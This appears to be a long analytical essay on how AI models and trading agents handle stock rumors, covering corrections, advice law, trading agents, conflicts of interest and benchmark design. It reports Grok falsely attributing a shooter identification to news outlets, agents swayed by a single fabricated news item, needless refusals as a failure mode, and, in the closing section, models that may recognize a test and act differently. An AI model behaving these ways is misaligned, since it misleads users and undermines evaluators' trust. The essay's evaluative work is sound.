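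An assistant should not treat its own earlier answers as evidence. They stay in the conversation, and the assistant can rely on them as easily as on a new search result, so it may repeat "no official has confirmed this" long after an official has. The time at the end of each answer helps both the user and the assistant see how old the information is.

If the answer has changed, the first sentence should say so. The assistant should then make clear whether it had been wrong or whether the facts had changed. The noon answer on November 30 was accurate when the assistant gave it, so the evening version needed only an update. An assistant that had told a user on December 1 that the whole rumor was false would have made an error, and should have corrected it the next day:

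> I need to correct what I told you yesterday. I said the encryption rumor was false, but I only had evidence about Anthropic's published papers. US agencies said today that AI companies have also found weaknesses in some encryption now in use. The agencies see no immediate, widespread threat, and they haven't named the methods affected.

This correction repeats the earlier mistake once, explains how it happened and replaces it with something specific. The replacement matters because people often keep using information after learning it was wrong. In *Sources of the continued influence effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested flammable materials in a closet were to blame, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the materials to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction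 came with another cause, such as arson.

When a rumor about a stock is discredited, the correction should therefore offer another explanation for the price move if there is a good one. If there isn't, the assistant should say that the move has no known cause, because otherwise the user will probably keep attributing it to the rumor.

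## How should the answer change with the user and the setting?

An assistant should judge a rumor the same way no matter who asks, but what it does next should depend on the setting. It should be strictest when it can place trades, because a correction cannot undo a trade. It should say less about anonymous claims when its readers did not ask about them, as in a brokerage app or a public reply. A shareholder who has to make a decision usually needs more detail.

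### "Should I sell?"

The law treats a recommendation differently from a fact. The US Investment Advisers Act covers people who are paid to advise others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover publishers of genuine publications that give every reader the same impersonal advice. EU law defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction that is suited, or presented as suited, to a particular person. Under both definitions, "The stock is up 12% on an unconfirmed report" is information, while "You retire next year, so sell half" looks like advice.

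Chatbots fit these categories badly because they write each answer for one person but are open to everyone. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says it is unsettled whether an autonomous system that recommends trades gives "investment advice" in the US. If it does, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the company that licenses the tool. The rules are clearer for registered firms. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) says US regulators have stated that a firm's duties stay the same when it uses AI to make recommendations, so a broker's own assistant has less freedom than ChatGPT.

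The FCA, the UK's markets regulator, holds that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this "deserves serious scrutiny." A review for the FCA recommended that it examine within three to six months how its rules apply to conversations with chatbots (Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026)). In October an FCA board member said the regulatory boundary was becoming blurred (Professional Adviser's *FCA* (2026)). Days later, another official said the regulator would not push for new legislation (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026)).

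*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) found that about 26% of UK adults trust general-purpose assistants for financial advice, although few know that the formal routes to compensation do not apply. But telling users to ask a financial adviser is a poor substitute for an answer, because only 9% of consumers use traditional advice, and hardly anyone can reach an adviser while a price is moving.

An assistant can still set out what depends on the decision. Take the earlier example of a stock that rose from $100 to $112 on a takeover report and would reach about $130 on a bid. A user who owns 100 shares has these choices:

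| Choice now | Value if a bid comes | Value if none comes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all 100 shares | $13,000 | $10,000 |
| Sell 50 | $12,100 | $10,600 |
| Sell all 100 | $11,200 | $11,200 |

Keeping the shares is better on average if the chance of a bid is above 40%. About a third of newspaper takeover reports lead to a bid, so the current price looks slightly high. Only the user knows whether they can afford to risk losing $1,200 for a chance to gain $1,800. The table leaves out taxes, and the shares could fall below $100.

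The assistant should also explain how each type of sell order can go wrong in a fast market. A market order sells at whatever price is available, which may be well below the price on the screen. A limit order sets a minimum price but may never go through. A stop order becomes a market order once the price falls to a chosen level. During the false United Airlines bankruptcy report in 2008, a stop order at $10 could have sold the shares at almost any price down to $3, hours before they recovered most of the loss.

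A reply could read:

> I'd leave the decision to you. One newspaper reports takeover talks, citing unnamed people, and the company hasn't commented. About a third of such reports led to a bid within a year. A bid might lift the shares to about $130, and without one they could fall back to $100 or lower. Selling some would reduce both the possible gain and the possible loss. If you sell, a limit order lets you set the lowest price you'll accept. The company reports earnings on Thursday and may address the rumor then. I last checked at 2:15 p.m. New York time.

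### Explanations that nobody asked for

Robinhood, an American brokerage app, shows AI-written summaries called Cortex Digests to customers who pay $5 a month for its Gold service. The summaries appear on a stock's page and explain what may be moving the price.

Robinhood's *Cortex Digests methodology* lists news providers such as Benzinga and MT Newswires among the sources, along with research reports, analyst ratings, market data and Robinhood customers' combined trading activity. It does not mention company announcements or regulatory filings, though the list may be incomplete. Customer activity is a risky source for explaining a price. If customers buy because of a rumor and the digest then cites heavy buying, that buying can look like independent support for the rumor.

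Robinhood says it applies guardrails for "factual consistency." But the July 2025 version of its *Cortex Digests Disclosure* warns that the company has not verified third-party statements. Presumably the guardrails check that a digest matches its sources. A digest that accurately summarized CNBC's April 7, 2025 tariff banner would have passed such a check.

When news breaks, Robinhood publishes a new digest outside the normal schedule, marks it with a lightning bolt, and notifies anyone reading the old one. A digest may change as soon as five minutes after it appears, depending on how much news there is. Even so, a digest written at 10:16 on April 7 and its replacement at 10:21 could both have contained the false headline, because the first reported denial came at 10:33. Robinhood also says it has no obligation to update a digest that becomes inaccurate.

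Digests cover the stocks whose pages customers view most. This probably leaves out most of the thinly traded companies that manipulators prefer, but it favors famous companies, whose takeover rumors come true less often. According to Robinhood's *Cortex Digests*, data may be unavailable during a corporate action such as a merger. A rumored merger is not yet a corporate action, so a digest might be available during the rumor and disappear once the deal is real. The app should explain the gap, or customers may think there is no news.

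The disclaimers say that a digest is not advice, research or a recommendation, and that Robinhood does not guarantee its accuracy. They may help Robinhood legally, but they apply equally to an earnings figure from the company and a rumor from a blog. Customers need a warning next to each unconfirmed claim.

An unrequested explanation should meet a higher standard than a reply to someone who has already seen the headline. It can mention a takeover report from a newspaper that did its own reporting, as long as the same sentence gives the source and the report's status. If only anonymous posts offer a cause, it is better to say there is "no confirmed explanation." Unlike a chat window, an app can notify everyone who opened a digest that later proved wrong.

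### Replies in public

Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, answers questions in public posts. After the activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, Grok falsely claimed that news outlets including CNN and the *New York Times* had identified a registered Democrat from Utah as the shooter. The man it named was a 77-year-old retired banker who lived in Toronto, according to *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report by the news agency AFP published in The Star. Thousands of posts called him the culprit, though AFP does not say how many of them relied on Grok.

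The reply was about a crime, but the same mistake about a company could move its share price. If an assistant posted "Reuters reports that the company has received a bid" when Reuters had reported no such thing, the post would look like confirmation. People who had never heard the rumor would see the post, and other assistants might later find it in a search.

Someone who owns a stock can also ask publicly, "Is it true that this company is about to be bought?" to get a widely followed account to discuss the rumor. Readers would learn of the rumor even from the reply "I found no confirmation of a bid." If the rumor's only source is an unknown account, the assistant should say that it found no news from the company that explains the price, without mentioning the alleged bid.

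When a public reply mentions a rumor, the assistant should call it unconfirmed in the same sentence, because people will copy that sentence without the rest. It should also open any link it cites and check that the page supports the claim. If the reply proves wrong, the assistant should correct it in the same thread and mark or delete the original.

### Agents that can trade

In 2026 several brokers began letting AI agents place trades for ordinary customers. The table draws on Robinhood (2026), *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (The News International, 2026), *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), *Put institutional power to work* (Robinhood), and *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries* (Chen, 2026).

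| Service | Introduced in 2026 | What the agent can do | Approval of each trade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, with a customer's own agent | May | Trade stocks from a separate account | The customer can waive it | Robinhood |
| Coinbase for Agents | June | Trade and make payments | Depends on limits the customer sets | The News International |
| Robinhood Agents | September | Research and trade on plain-English instructions | On by default | Robinhood |
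| Interactive Brokers | Third quarter | Trade stocks and options worldwide | Eligible clients can waive it | Chen |

Roberts describes approval in Robinhood Agents as opt-in, but Robinhood says it is on by default. This matters because many people never change a default. The comparison site Finder reports that approvals were still rolling out for customers who connect an outside agent.

Other brokers have been more cautious. Charles Schwab's pilot bars the connected model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026). Webull offers a mode in which an agent can only research and watch.

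Robinhood offered its agents to all its roughly 29 million customers. By late September, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents, and agents were "transacting" on the platform almost 30 million times a day. That is about 200 times a day per account, so the figure probably includes requests for prices and other data as well as trades.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists tools that let outside agents see prices, positions and past orders, and simulate and place new orders. None of the tools retrieves news or company announcements, so an agent that reads about a takeover elsewhere cannot use them to check whether the company has confirmed it. The simulation gives warnings before a trade, but nothing suggests that they cover whether a rumor is true.

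Seven members of Congress asked the SEC in June whether it had assessed the risk that agents could act on "social media rumors." They also warned that agents with similar training could all trade in the same direction (Foster and Sherman, 2026). In Wang and Saxena's experiments, a single fabricated news item often changed an agent's decision, so a manipulator who knew which news sources popular agents read would not need to persuade any people.

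Requiring approval can cost the user money, because the price may move while they are asleep. Robinhood advertises "Loops" that would trade overnight, though its product page lists them as coming soon. But speed helps only if trading on the rumor is profitable. With the prices from the earlier example and a one in three chance of a bid, a share bought at $112 is worth $110 on average, so buying quickly loses the user $2 a share. If the price had risen only to $106, buying would gain $4 a share on average, and waiting would cost the user money. An agent often cannot tell whether the price is above or below what the share is worth on average.

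The best rule is that an agent should not trade *because of* a rumor unless one of two things has happened:

- An official source has confirmed the specific claim that the trade depends on.
- The user has approved that trade after learning that the claim is unconfirmed.

The second option is necessary because many companies never respond to rumors. It also lets a shareholder sell on a report of fraud that the company has an incentive to deny. The approval request should state the claim, its origin and the current price, because a request like "Buy 50 shares at $112?" omits the claim behind the trade.

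An agent with standing instructions to trade should check whether a rumor is enough to trigger them. It can follow "Sell if the price falls 10%" even if a rumor caused the fall, because that instruction depends only on the price. If the instruction is "Sell if regulators open an investigation", an anonymous post does not establish that they have opened one, so the agent should ask the user, or wait for the regulator or the company to confirm it.

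Some users will want an agent that trades on every takeover rumor. It is their money, and a separate account with a low limit keeps their losses small. But thousands of such agents buying the same small stock would push up its price for everyone, so I would still require approval for rumors that come only from anonymous accounts.

Robinhood makes customers responsible for their agents' trades. According to Roberts, the company compares an agent's suggestions to those a customer might get from the internet or a friend. The comparison fails when the agent trades without asking, because a customer still decides whether to act on a friend's suggestion.

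FINRA is stricter with brokerage firms. Almazora (2026) reports in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that on December 7, 2026, it suggested safeguards that include keeping agents out of trading and payment systems altogether. This advice seems to concern agents that brokers use themselves, but customers' agents presumably need at least as much protection against false reports.

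### Requests that are themselves a warning

Sometimes the user wants to spread a rumor, or seems to know something that the public does not. An assistant can decline part of such a request and still help with the rest:

| Request | Decline | Still help with |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a post telling people to buy before the bid is announced" | A post that treats the bid as certain or urges people to buy | A post that gives the source, calls the bid unconfirmed and says that the writer owns shares |
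| "Give me ten versions for different accounts" | All of them, because they would make one person look like ten sources | Explaining what is publicly known |
| "My sister works there and says they'll sign on Friday. How much should I buy?" | Sizing or timing the trade, or estimating what the tip is worth | Explaining insider trading law and where to get legal advice |
| "How does a pump and dump work?" | Nothing, unless other messages show a plan to run one | A full explanation |

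The first request is the hardest to judge because people often post about their investments and most of them are not manipulators. The assistant does not need to guess the user's motive, since an accurate post serves an honest user and is of little use to a dishonest one. The assistant should treat fake documents differently. A request for an offer letter template may look harmless, as in the Touchstone case, but the assistant should stop if the user asks for an invented bidder or a forged signature.

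In the US, trading on inside information is generally illegal if the trader, or the person who passed it on, breached a duty to keep it confidential. EU law bans such trading more broadly and also restricts disclosing the information. If a user has heard about a deal from their sister, the tip may be wrong, or the company may already have announced the deal, so the assistant can check public sources for an announcement. If it finds none, it should advise the user not to trade or pass on the tip before getting legal advice. It should do this without accusing the user, since many people who repeat such a tip do not realize that using it could be a crime.

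An agent can create the same problem without being asked. Suppose a user connects it to a work email and a brokerage account. The agent reads about an unannounced merger in an email and buys the target's shares because they fit the user's strategy. The user may not know about the trade. LexBlog notes that fraud and manipulation laws often depend on intent, which is harder to prove when no person made the decision. An agent that has seen what appears to be inside information about a company should therefore refuse to trade that company's securities and tell the user why.

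### The assistant's own maker

Now that Anthropic is a listed company, Claude receives questions about its own maker's shares. Google's Gemini has long been in the same position. The assistant should always disclose the connection. If Claude had given the sample answers about the encryption rumor, each would have needed something like this:

> Anthropic made me, so I have a conflict of interest here. I don't speak for the company, and I have no inside knowledge of its plans.

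The second sentence prevents a misunderstanding specific to this case. If Claude says there is no evidence of a broken encryption standard, a user could mistake the answer for a denial by Anthropic. A screenshot might then circulate as an official disclosure.

Disclosing a conflict of interest is not enough, because the user still does not know how large the bias is or which way it runs. A model might play down bad news about its maker, or be unusually harsh to seem fair. It might also leave out an unfavorable report, and even a user who knows about the conflict would not know it was missing.

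In 2023, the US SEC proposed a rule that went beyond disclosure. It would have required investment advisers to "eliminate or neutralize" conflicts of interest arising from their use of AI. The agency withdrew it in 2025, according to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors’ AI Use* (2025). Foster and Sherman have urged the SEC to return to the issue, and asked whether AI agents or the companies behind them will have to disclose conflicts and act in users' best interest.

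An assistant cannot remove its maker's interest in the answer, but it can rely less on its own judgment. Refusing to answer would remove the risk of bias, but it would leave users without help on some of the most heavily discussed stocks in the market. The assistant should instead link to the strongest independent reporting on each side, including reports that hurt its maker, and attribute any probability to a published count or an outside forecaster. It should not say whether it thinks the shares are cheap. An agent should trade its maker's shares only after the user approves the specific order, even if the user has waived approval for other stocks.

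The same conflict can be hard to see when another company's name is on the product. Customers of Robinhood Agents choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a customer could ask an Anthropic model whether to buy Anthropic, or an OpenAI model about one of OpenAI's competitors. The agent should then name the company that made the model, because "I'm your Robinhood agent" would hide the conflict.

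## How could this behavior be tested?

The most direct test would collect several hundred real rumors, save the information an assistant could have found at the time, and compare the assistant's answers with what later happened. Existing benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with known answers) mostly measure whether a model can distinguish genuine financial news from an altered copy, which is a different skill.

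### Financial misinformation benchmarks

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, built 1,826 pairs of paragraphs from Yahoo Finance news. One paragraph in each pair is genuine. GPT-4.1 rewrote the other to change a number, reverse a statement, exaggerate its tone or substitute a different cause. In the main task, called "reference-free" detection, a model judges whether a single paragraph is true without search or other evidence. The best of 14 models got 53.6% right, and guessing would give 50%. When the researchers showed both versions and asked what kind of change separated them, 12 of the 14 models scored between 85% and 98%.

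Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on labeled examples of a task, greatly raised scores on the single-paragraph task. The system described in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task* (Hoang and Nguyen, 2026) won a competition based on this benchmark, scoring 96.3% on the private test set, still without outside evidence. GPT-4.1 scored 57% on the same set.

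The jump has two likely explanations, neither of which would help a model assess a new rumor. The fine-tuned model may have learned the writing habits of GPT-4.1, which produced every altered paragraph. It may also have seen the other half of a pair during training. For example, one genuine paragraph says that Hilton's shares have risen 11.2% since its last earnings report, and the altered copy says 0.6%. A model trained on the first could reject the second without assessing whether it was plausible. Hoang and Nguyen found that the errors in their development tests came from stories whose genuine version was missing from the training data. Even their smallest model scored 96%, though with only half a billion parameters it can't have stored much information about the finances of 223 companies. A stricter test would keep both halves of each pair, and all articles about the same event, out of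 the training data.

*MFMDQwen* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined this benchmark with eight other question sets in English, Chinese, Bengali and Greek. Its fine-tuned model scored 95.4% on the text-only paragraphs but only 70% on 140 claims that came with passages from company reports. The base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 75% on those claims, or 81% when it reasoned before answering. The sample is small, but fine-tuning may have made the model slightly worse at checking claims against evidence, which an assistant has to do.

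### Why the text alone cannot settle a breaking claim

Both versions of the Hilton paragraph are fluent and plausible, and a reader can tell which is right only by checking the share price. A rumor is harder to check, because the fact that would confirm or refute it may not be public yet. The sentence "the companies are in talks" reads the same whether or not it is true, so a method that looks only at the words must give the same answer in both cases.

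A report's wording gives some evidence of whether it is true, such as a named takeover price, but far too little to settle the question. Style is an even worse guide. Jiang and colleagues found that a model accepted a McDonald's earnings story with made-up figures because it read like a Reuters report.

Often the right answer is that nobody can tell yet. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes that answer in a benchmark of 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025. Models receive the evidence available three days before an event, on the day, or three days after it. If that evidence is insufficient, the correct label is "Ambiguous."

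Three days before the event, "Ambiguous" was correct for 84% of the claims. GPT-5.2 got 81% right, but Llama 3.3 70B chose "real" or "fake" so often that it got only 24%. A program that always answered "Ambiguous" would have beaten all 18 models in the main comparison. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a measure that gives each label equal weight. On that measure, GPT-5.2 scored 64 out of 100, and the program that always answered "Ambiguous" would have scored about 30.

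That fixes the scoring, but the label is still too coarse for an investor, because "ambiguous" covers both a rumor with a 10% chance of being true and one with a 60% chance.

### Choosing the rumors

Researchers should record rumors as they appear, under a rule fixed in advance, such as including every takeover report in a given list of newspapers and social media accounts. If they worked backward from later news, they would miss many rumors that quietly came to nothing. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that news favors events that happened, so questions written from old articles differ from those people would have asked at the time.

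Each rumor then needs a question with a deadline and a named source for the outcome, for example "Will anyone announce a public bid for this company within 30 days?" A partly true rumor needs several questions. Suppose a newspaper reports that company B will offer $50 a share for company A, and company C then offers $48. The report was right about a bid but wrong about the bidder and the price. Averaging the scores within each rumor keeps a detailed rumor from counting more than a vague one.

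The deadline must have passed for every rumor in the test set. Suppose researchers in December ask whether rumors from June led to a bid within a year. The only rumors with a known outcome are those that have already led to a bid, so the answer is always yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set, and at least 10% in another, had answers that could be inferred this way.

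The outcomes should also be later than the model's training data, or the model may reproduce them from that data. A developer's stated cutoff date is only a guide. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after that date, or using only outcomes from after the model's release.

Even partial memorization can distort a model's score. Suppose a model would give a rumor a 30% chance if it had not memorized anything about the outcome, but forecasts 65% because it has partly memorized that the rumor came true. Its squared error falls by three quarters, from 0.49 to about 0.12. Zhang and Stadie (2026) derive this result in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They also show that a common check for memorization, comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, does not work. They used only questions whose outcomes came after the cutoff, so no model could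 have memorized them, and split them into earlier and later ones. Four of five leading models still did better on the earlier ones, probably because their training data was closer in time to those questions. A safer check is to give the same questions to a similar model whose training ended before any of the outcomes.

A test set that is both recent and large is hard to build. The newspapers Ahern and Sosyura studied reported only about 42 takeover rumors a year, so collecting 300 from them would take seven years. A usable set would have to add rumors from other countries and social media, and rumors about executives, earnings and regulators. Collecting it would also provide base rates for those other events, which nobody has yet counted.

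### Freezing the evidence

To test an assistant on the first minutes of a rumor, researchers need the pages that existed then, which a search engine's date filter does not reliably return. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on about 390 forecasting questions, using date filters to request only pages from before each question opened. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained major information from after that date. Some sites had updated an old page, and others showed new headlines beside an old article. In a forecasting test, a model's average squared error fell from 0.24 to 0.11 when it was given such pages.

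Several research groups therefore store pages in advance. *FutureSim* (2026) takes agents through past events day by day and lets them read only articles published up to the simulated date, from a collection of 7.36 million. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines a news archive with live web search. A separate model, which is given neither the question nor its answer, checks most web pages and withholds any that contain later information. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages.

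Daily archives are too infrequent for stock rumors, because the evidence can change within minutes, as it did with the tariff headline of April 7, 2025. Researchers would need software that saves the search results as soon as a rumor appears and again after five minutes, an hour, a day and a week.

The software should also save announcements from the company, the exchange and any regulator involved. In Wang and colleagues' test, adding web search to the news archive helped most with questions about technology, health and culture. They think this was because the archive lacked the company, regulator or industry pages that often had the decisive information.

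The order of search results can also leak information, because search engines rank old pages partly by what became important later. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, even though the pandemic didn't make it famous until more than a year after that date. Saving the results in their original order avoids this problem.

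Comparing a model's forecasts with a prediction market's is a useful way to check for leaks of any kind. *OWE-Bench* (2026) had a model predict the outcomes of 150 questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. The model did about as well as the market with saved search results, but with only a date filter, its average squared error was 0.052 lower than the market's. That gap is more likely a sign of leaked information than of skill.

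### Changing one thing at a time

Real rumors differ in many ways, so testing an assistant on them cannot show why it believed one. Researchers can find out with matched pairs, in which the user's question and the search results are identical except for one change. That change can either add evidence or only make the claim look more credible.

| Change to the search results | What the assistant's estimate should do |
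|---|---|
| A second newspaper reports the talks from its own sources | Rise |
| A second newspaper repeats the first report and credits it | Stay about the same |
| The company specifically denies being in talks | Fall sharply |
| The anonymous account gains a verification badge that anyone can buy | Stay about the same |
| The anonymous post adds "BREAKING" and capital letters | Stay about the same |

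An assistant could pass the last two rows by ignoring sources, so it should get credit only if it also responds to the new evidence in the first and third rows.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) built pairs of this kind. They gave 13 models conflicting facts about fictional people and organizations, and changed only the source of each fact. The models generally trusted governments most, then newspapers, then individuals, but repeating a fact from a less trusted source could reverse that preference. An assistant answering questions about a stock rumor can reasonably trust an established newspaper over an unknown account, but it shouldn't give a report more weight just because others have copied it.

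Fictional companies would keep a model from using what it remembers. Researchers should also run each pair with the pages in both orders, as Schuster and colleagues did, because models can favor whatever comes first or last.

A claim's appearance may influence AI agents even more than its source's authority. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), AI research agents adopted 61% of misleading claims from high-authority sources and 46% from low-authority ones. They adopted 61% of claims presented as academic papers and 37.5% of those presented as social media posts.

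Matched pairs should also test whether an assistant notices which of two statements is newer. On July 1, 2026, Wang and colleagues asked models whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by September 15. After searching the live web, four models put the chance between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a launch window relayed on social media, although the head of the program had more recently pointed to the end of the year or later. The launch did not happen in time. A matched pair could keep both statements and swap their dates.

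*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) describes a way to test how assistants handle new evidence by asking the same question before and after a dated piece of news. For stock rumors, researchers should ask both times in the same conversation, so they can see whether the assistant tells the user that its answer has changed.

### A live arm

In the live part of the test, researchers would ask the actual apps questions within minutes of a new rumor, save the answers, and wait for the outcome. The outcome can't leak into the answers, because nobody knows it yet. Using the apps would also avoid the objection that OpenAI and Google made to Full Fact's test.

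Live testing takes months to produce results, and assistants tested in different months face different rumors. But if researchers run the recording software while they question the apps, they can reuse this month's rumors in next year's frozen test, as long as the models in that test finished training before the rumors began.

Researchers should ask their questions in private chats, since posting them publicly could spread the rumor. For the same reason, they should publish the answers only after the outcome is known.

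### Scoring the probabilities

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *y*)²

Here *N* is the number of claims, *p* is the probability the assistant gave a claim, and *y* is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. The table shows how five ways of answering would score on a set of rumors if one third of them were true.

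| Forecast | Squared gap on true rumors | Squared gap on false rumors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on true rumors, 25% on false ones | 0.250 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| Always 33% | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Always 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 | 0.303 |
| Always 0% | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

For example, an assistant that always says 5% has a gap of 0.95 on each true rumor and 0.05 on each false one. Its score is (1/3) × 0.95² + (2/3) × 0.05², or about 0.303.

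An assistant that calls every rumor false therefore scores worse than one that says 50% every time, which requires no knowledge. Accuracy alone would not show this, because the first assistant would still be right 67% of the time.

The Brier score also rewards honesty. If a rumor's real chance of being true is *q* and the assistant says *p*, its expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

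The first term on the right does not depend on what the assistant says. The second is a penalty for saying anything other than *q*. With *q* = 1/3, the first term is 0.222, and always saying 5% adds a penalty of 0.080.

That penalty nearly disappears if most rumors in the set are false. When only 10% are true, always saying 5% scores 0.0925, and always giving the correct base rate scores 0.09. The set therefore needs plenty of true rumors. Researchers should also report results for newspaper rumors and anonymous posts separately, and show how much the assistant improved on the base-rate score for each. In the table, the best forecaster's score of 0.125 is 44% below the 0.222 from always giving the base rate.

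That forecaster is badly calibrated, since every rumor it put at 50% came true and none it put at 25% did. It still scores far better than the perfectly calibrated assistant that always says 33%. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration alongside the Brier score and a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Many good answers contain no numerical probability. Researchers could show these answers to several readers and ask what probability they took from them. If an assistant writes "unlikely" and readers take that to mean 40%, researchers should treat 40% as the forecast. This would be better than asking the assistant for a number afterward, because the request might change its view and the user would never have seen the number.

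For comparison, GPT-6 Astra had a Brier score of about 0.17 on Wang and colleagues' 287 forecasting questions. On 54 questions linked to Polymarket, the best agents did about as well as the market. Those results are encouraging, but a score on one set of questions does not carry over to a set with a different share of true outcomes. Searching made the forecasts clearly worse on 11 of the 287 questions, seven of them about finance.

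### Grading the rest of the answer

An assistant can give a sensible probability in a poor answer. Graders should therefore also check six things:

| Item | A good answer | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Names the first traceable report, or says that the assistant could not find one | "Reports say" |
| Independence | Treats copies of one report as one source | "Five outlets confirm the talks" |
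| Official status | Gives the latest official statement and the part of the claim it covers | "The company denied it," when it disputed only the price |
| Dating | Gives the time of the last search and notices old pages | Presents last year's story as today's news |
| Needless refusal | Tells the user what is publicly known | "I can't discuss market rumors" |
| Unrequested advice | Explains the price move that the user asked about | "I'd sell before it drops" |

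To apply this rubric, graders need a key as well as the answer. Researchers need to write one for each rumor and each moment, listing the origin, the independent sources and the official statements that the saved pages contained. The statement "no comment from the company", for example, may be correct after five minutes and wrong after an hour.

Researchers should keep the six grades separate. If they added them up, an assistant could offset an invented confirmation by including the time and avoiding advice.

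Human graders disagree most about tone. When two annotators checked the altered paragraphs in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, they agreed on 96% of the changed numbers but only 85% of the exaggerated tones. Graders will probably also disagree about "unrequested advice", because a remark such as "many investors would wait" could be information or a hint.

High agreement can also be misleading when nearly every case gets the same grade. In another check, the same annotators agreed on almost 99% of the paragraphs. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was about zero because almost every paragraph belonged in one category. Grading needless refusals could produce the same result if they are rare. Researchers should therefore report how often graders agreed that a refusal *had* occurred.

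Model graders are much cheaper than human graders. El Lahib and colleagues had one rate how much each page revealed, and compared its ratings with human ratings of 134 pages. The ratings matched exactly for 76% of the pages, and most of the others differed by one step on the scale. That is good enough to compare assistants overall but not to judge a single answer. El Lahib and colleagues warn that the same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page the same way both times. A grader from a different developer would reduce this risk.

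Small grading errors matter most when failures are rare. Suppose 10% of answers omit the report's origin, and a model grader misjudges 5% of answers, whether or not they omit it. The measured failure rate will be 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14%. Having people grade a random sample of the same answers would let researchers detect and correct this bias.

### How many rumors are enough?

For a rate of one third, the 95% margin of error with 300 rumors is 1.96 × √[(1/3 × 2/3)/300], or about five percentage points. It is about nine points with 100 rumors and almost three with 1,200.

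Comparing two assistants on the same rumors is more precise, because the same chance outcomes affect both scores. For example, an assistant that always says 33% beats one that always says 50% by 0.028 on the Brier score. With 300 rumors, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.018, so the test would probably detect it, but with 100 rumors the margin is 0.031 and the test might miss it.

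Asking about 300 rumors at four moments each, in three wordings, produces 3,600 answers, but they still cover only 300 rumors. Rumors about the same company, or from the same week of market panic, also add less information than the same number of unrelated rumors would. Researchers should calculate the margin of error from separate events.

### What people do with the answer

An experiment with users could show whether an assistant's warning makes them less likely to act on a rumor.

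Researchers could show participants a fictional company's price chart and a takeover rumor about it. They would then randomly assign each participant to see no answer from an assistant, an answer that leaves the rumor out, an answer that gives the rumor's source and status, or one that also estimates the chance that the rumor is true. Some participants would rate how likely the rumor is to be true, others would decide whether to trade, and the rest would say whether they would share the rumor.

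Belief and sharing need separate measures because a large difference in one can accompany a small difference in the other. In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, a study in 27 European countries, participants rated 57% of real headlines and 34% of fake ones as mostly or completely real. They were willing to share 34% of the real headlines and 26% of the fake ones. The gap between real and fake headlines was therefore 23 percentage points for belief and eight for sharing.

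The groups should be separate because one question can affect the next. *I Think This News Is Accurate* found that people shared less fake news and more real news when they had to endorse its accuracy. A participant who had just rated a rumor's chance of being true might therefore become more careful about passing it on. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, half of the participants rated accuracy and the other half rated willingness to share, which avoided this problem.

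The experiment must also include rumors that turn out to be true. Otherwise, an answer that made people doubt everything would look like a success. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* found that people who had read advice on spotting fakes also believed real headlines less. Their average rating of those headlines fell from 4.90 to about 4.4.

Two further comparisons would be useful:

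- **People who have already heard the rumor.** *Combatting rumors around the French election* measured belief before and after people read a fact check. A similar design would show whether an assistant's answer changes the minds of users who arrive with the headline in their heads.
- **The same words from another source.** *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* compares identical information in a chat with a model, an article and a forum post. Showing the answer as a news article to some participants would reveal whether people trust it more *because* it comes from an assistant.

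People risk no money by saying they would buy a stock, so participants should trade with a small sum that they can keep. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who buy, researchers would need about 360 people for each version of the answer. Testing four versions with three separate outcomes would take about 4,300 people, or fewer if each person judges several rumors.

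### Recognizing and gaming the test

An assistant that recognizes a test may be more careful than usual, or work out the answer from being asked the question. Wang and colleagues told their agents to forecast as if it were July 1, 2026, but the software that ran OpenAI's models also gave them the real date. Those models could have concluded that the outcomes were already known.

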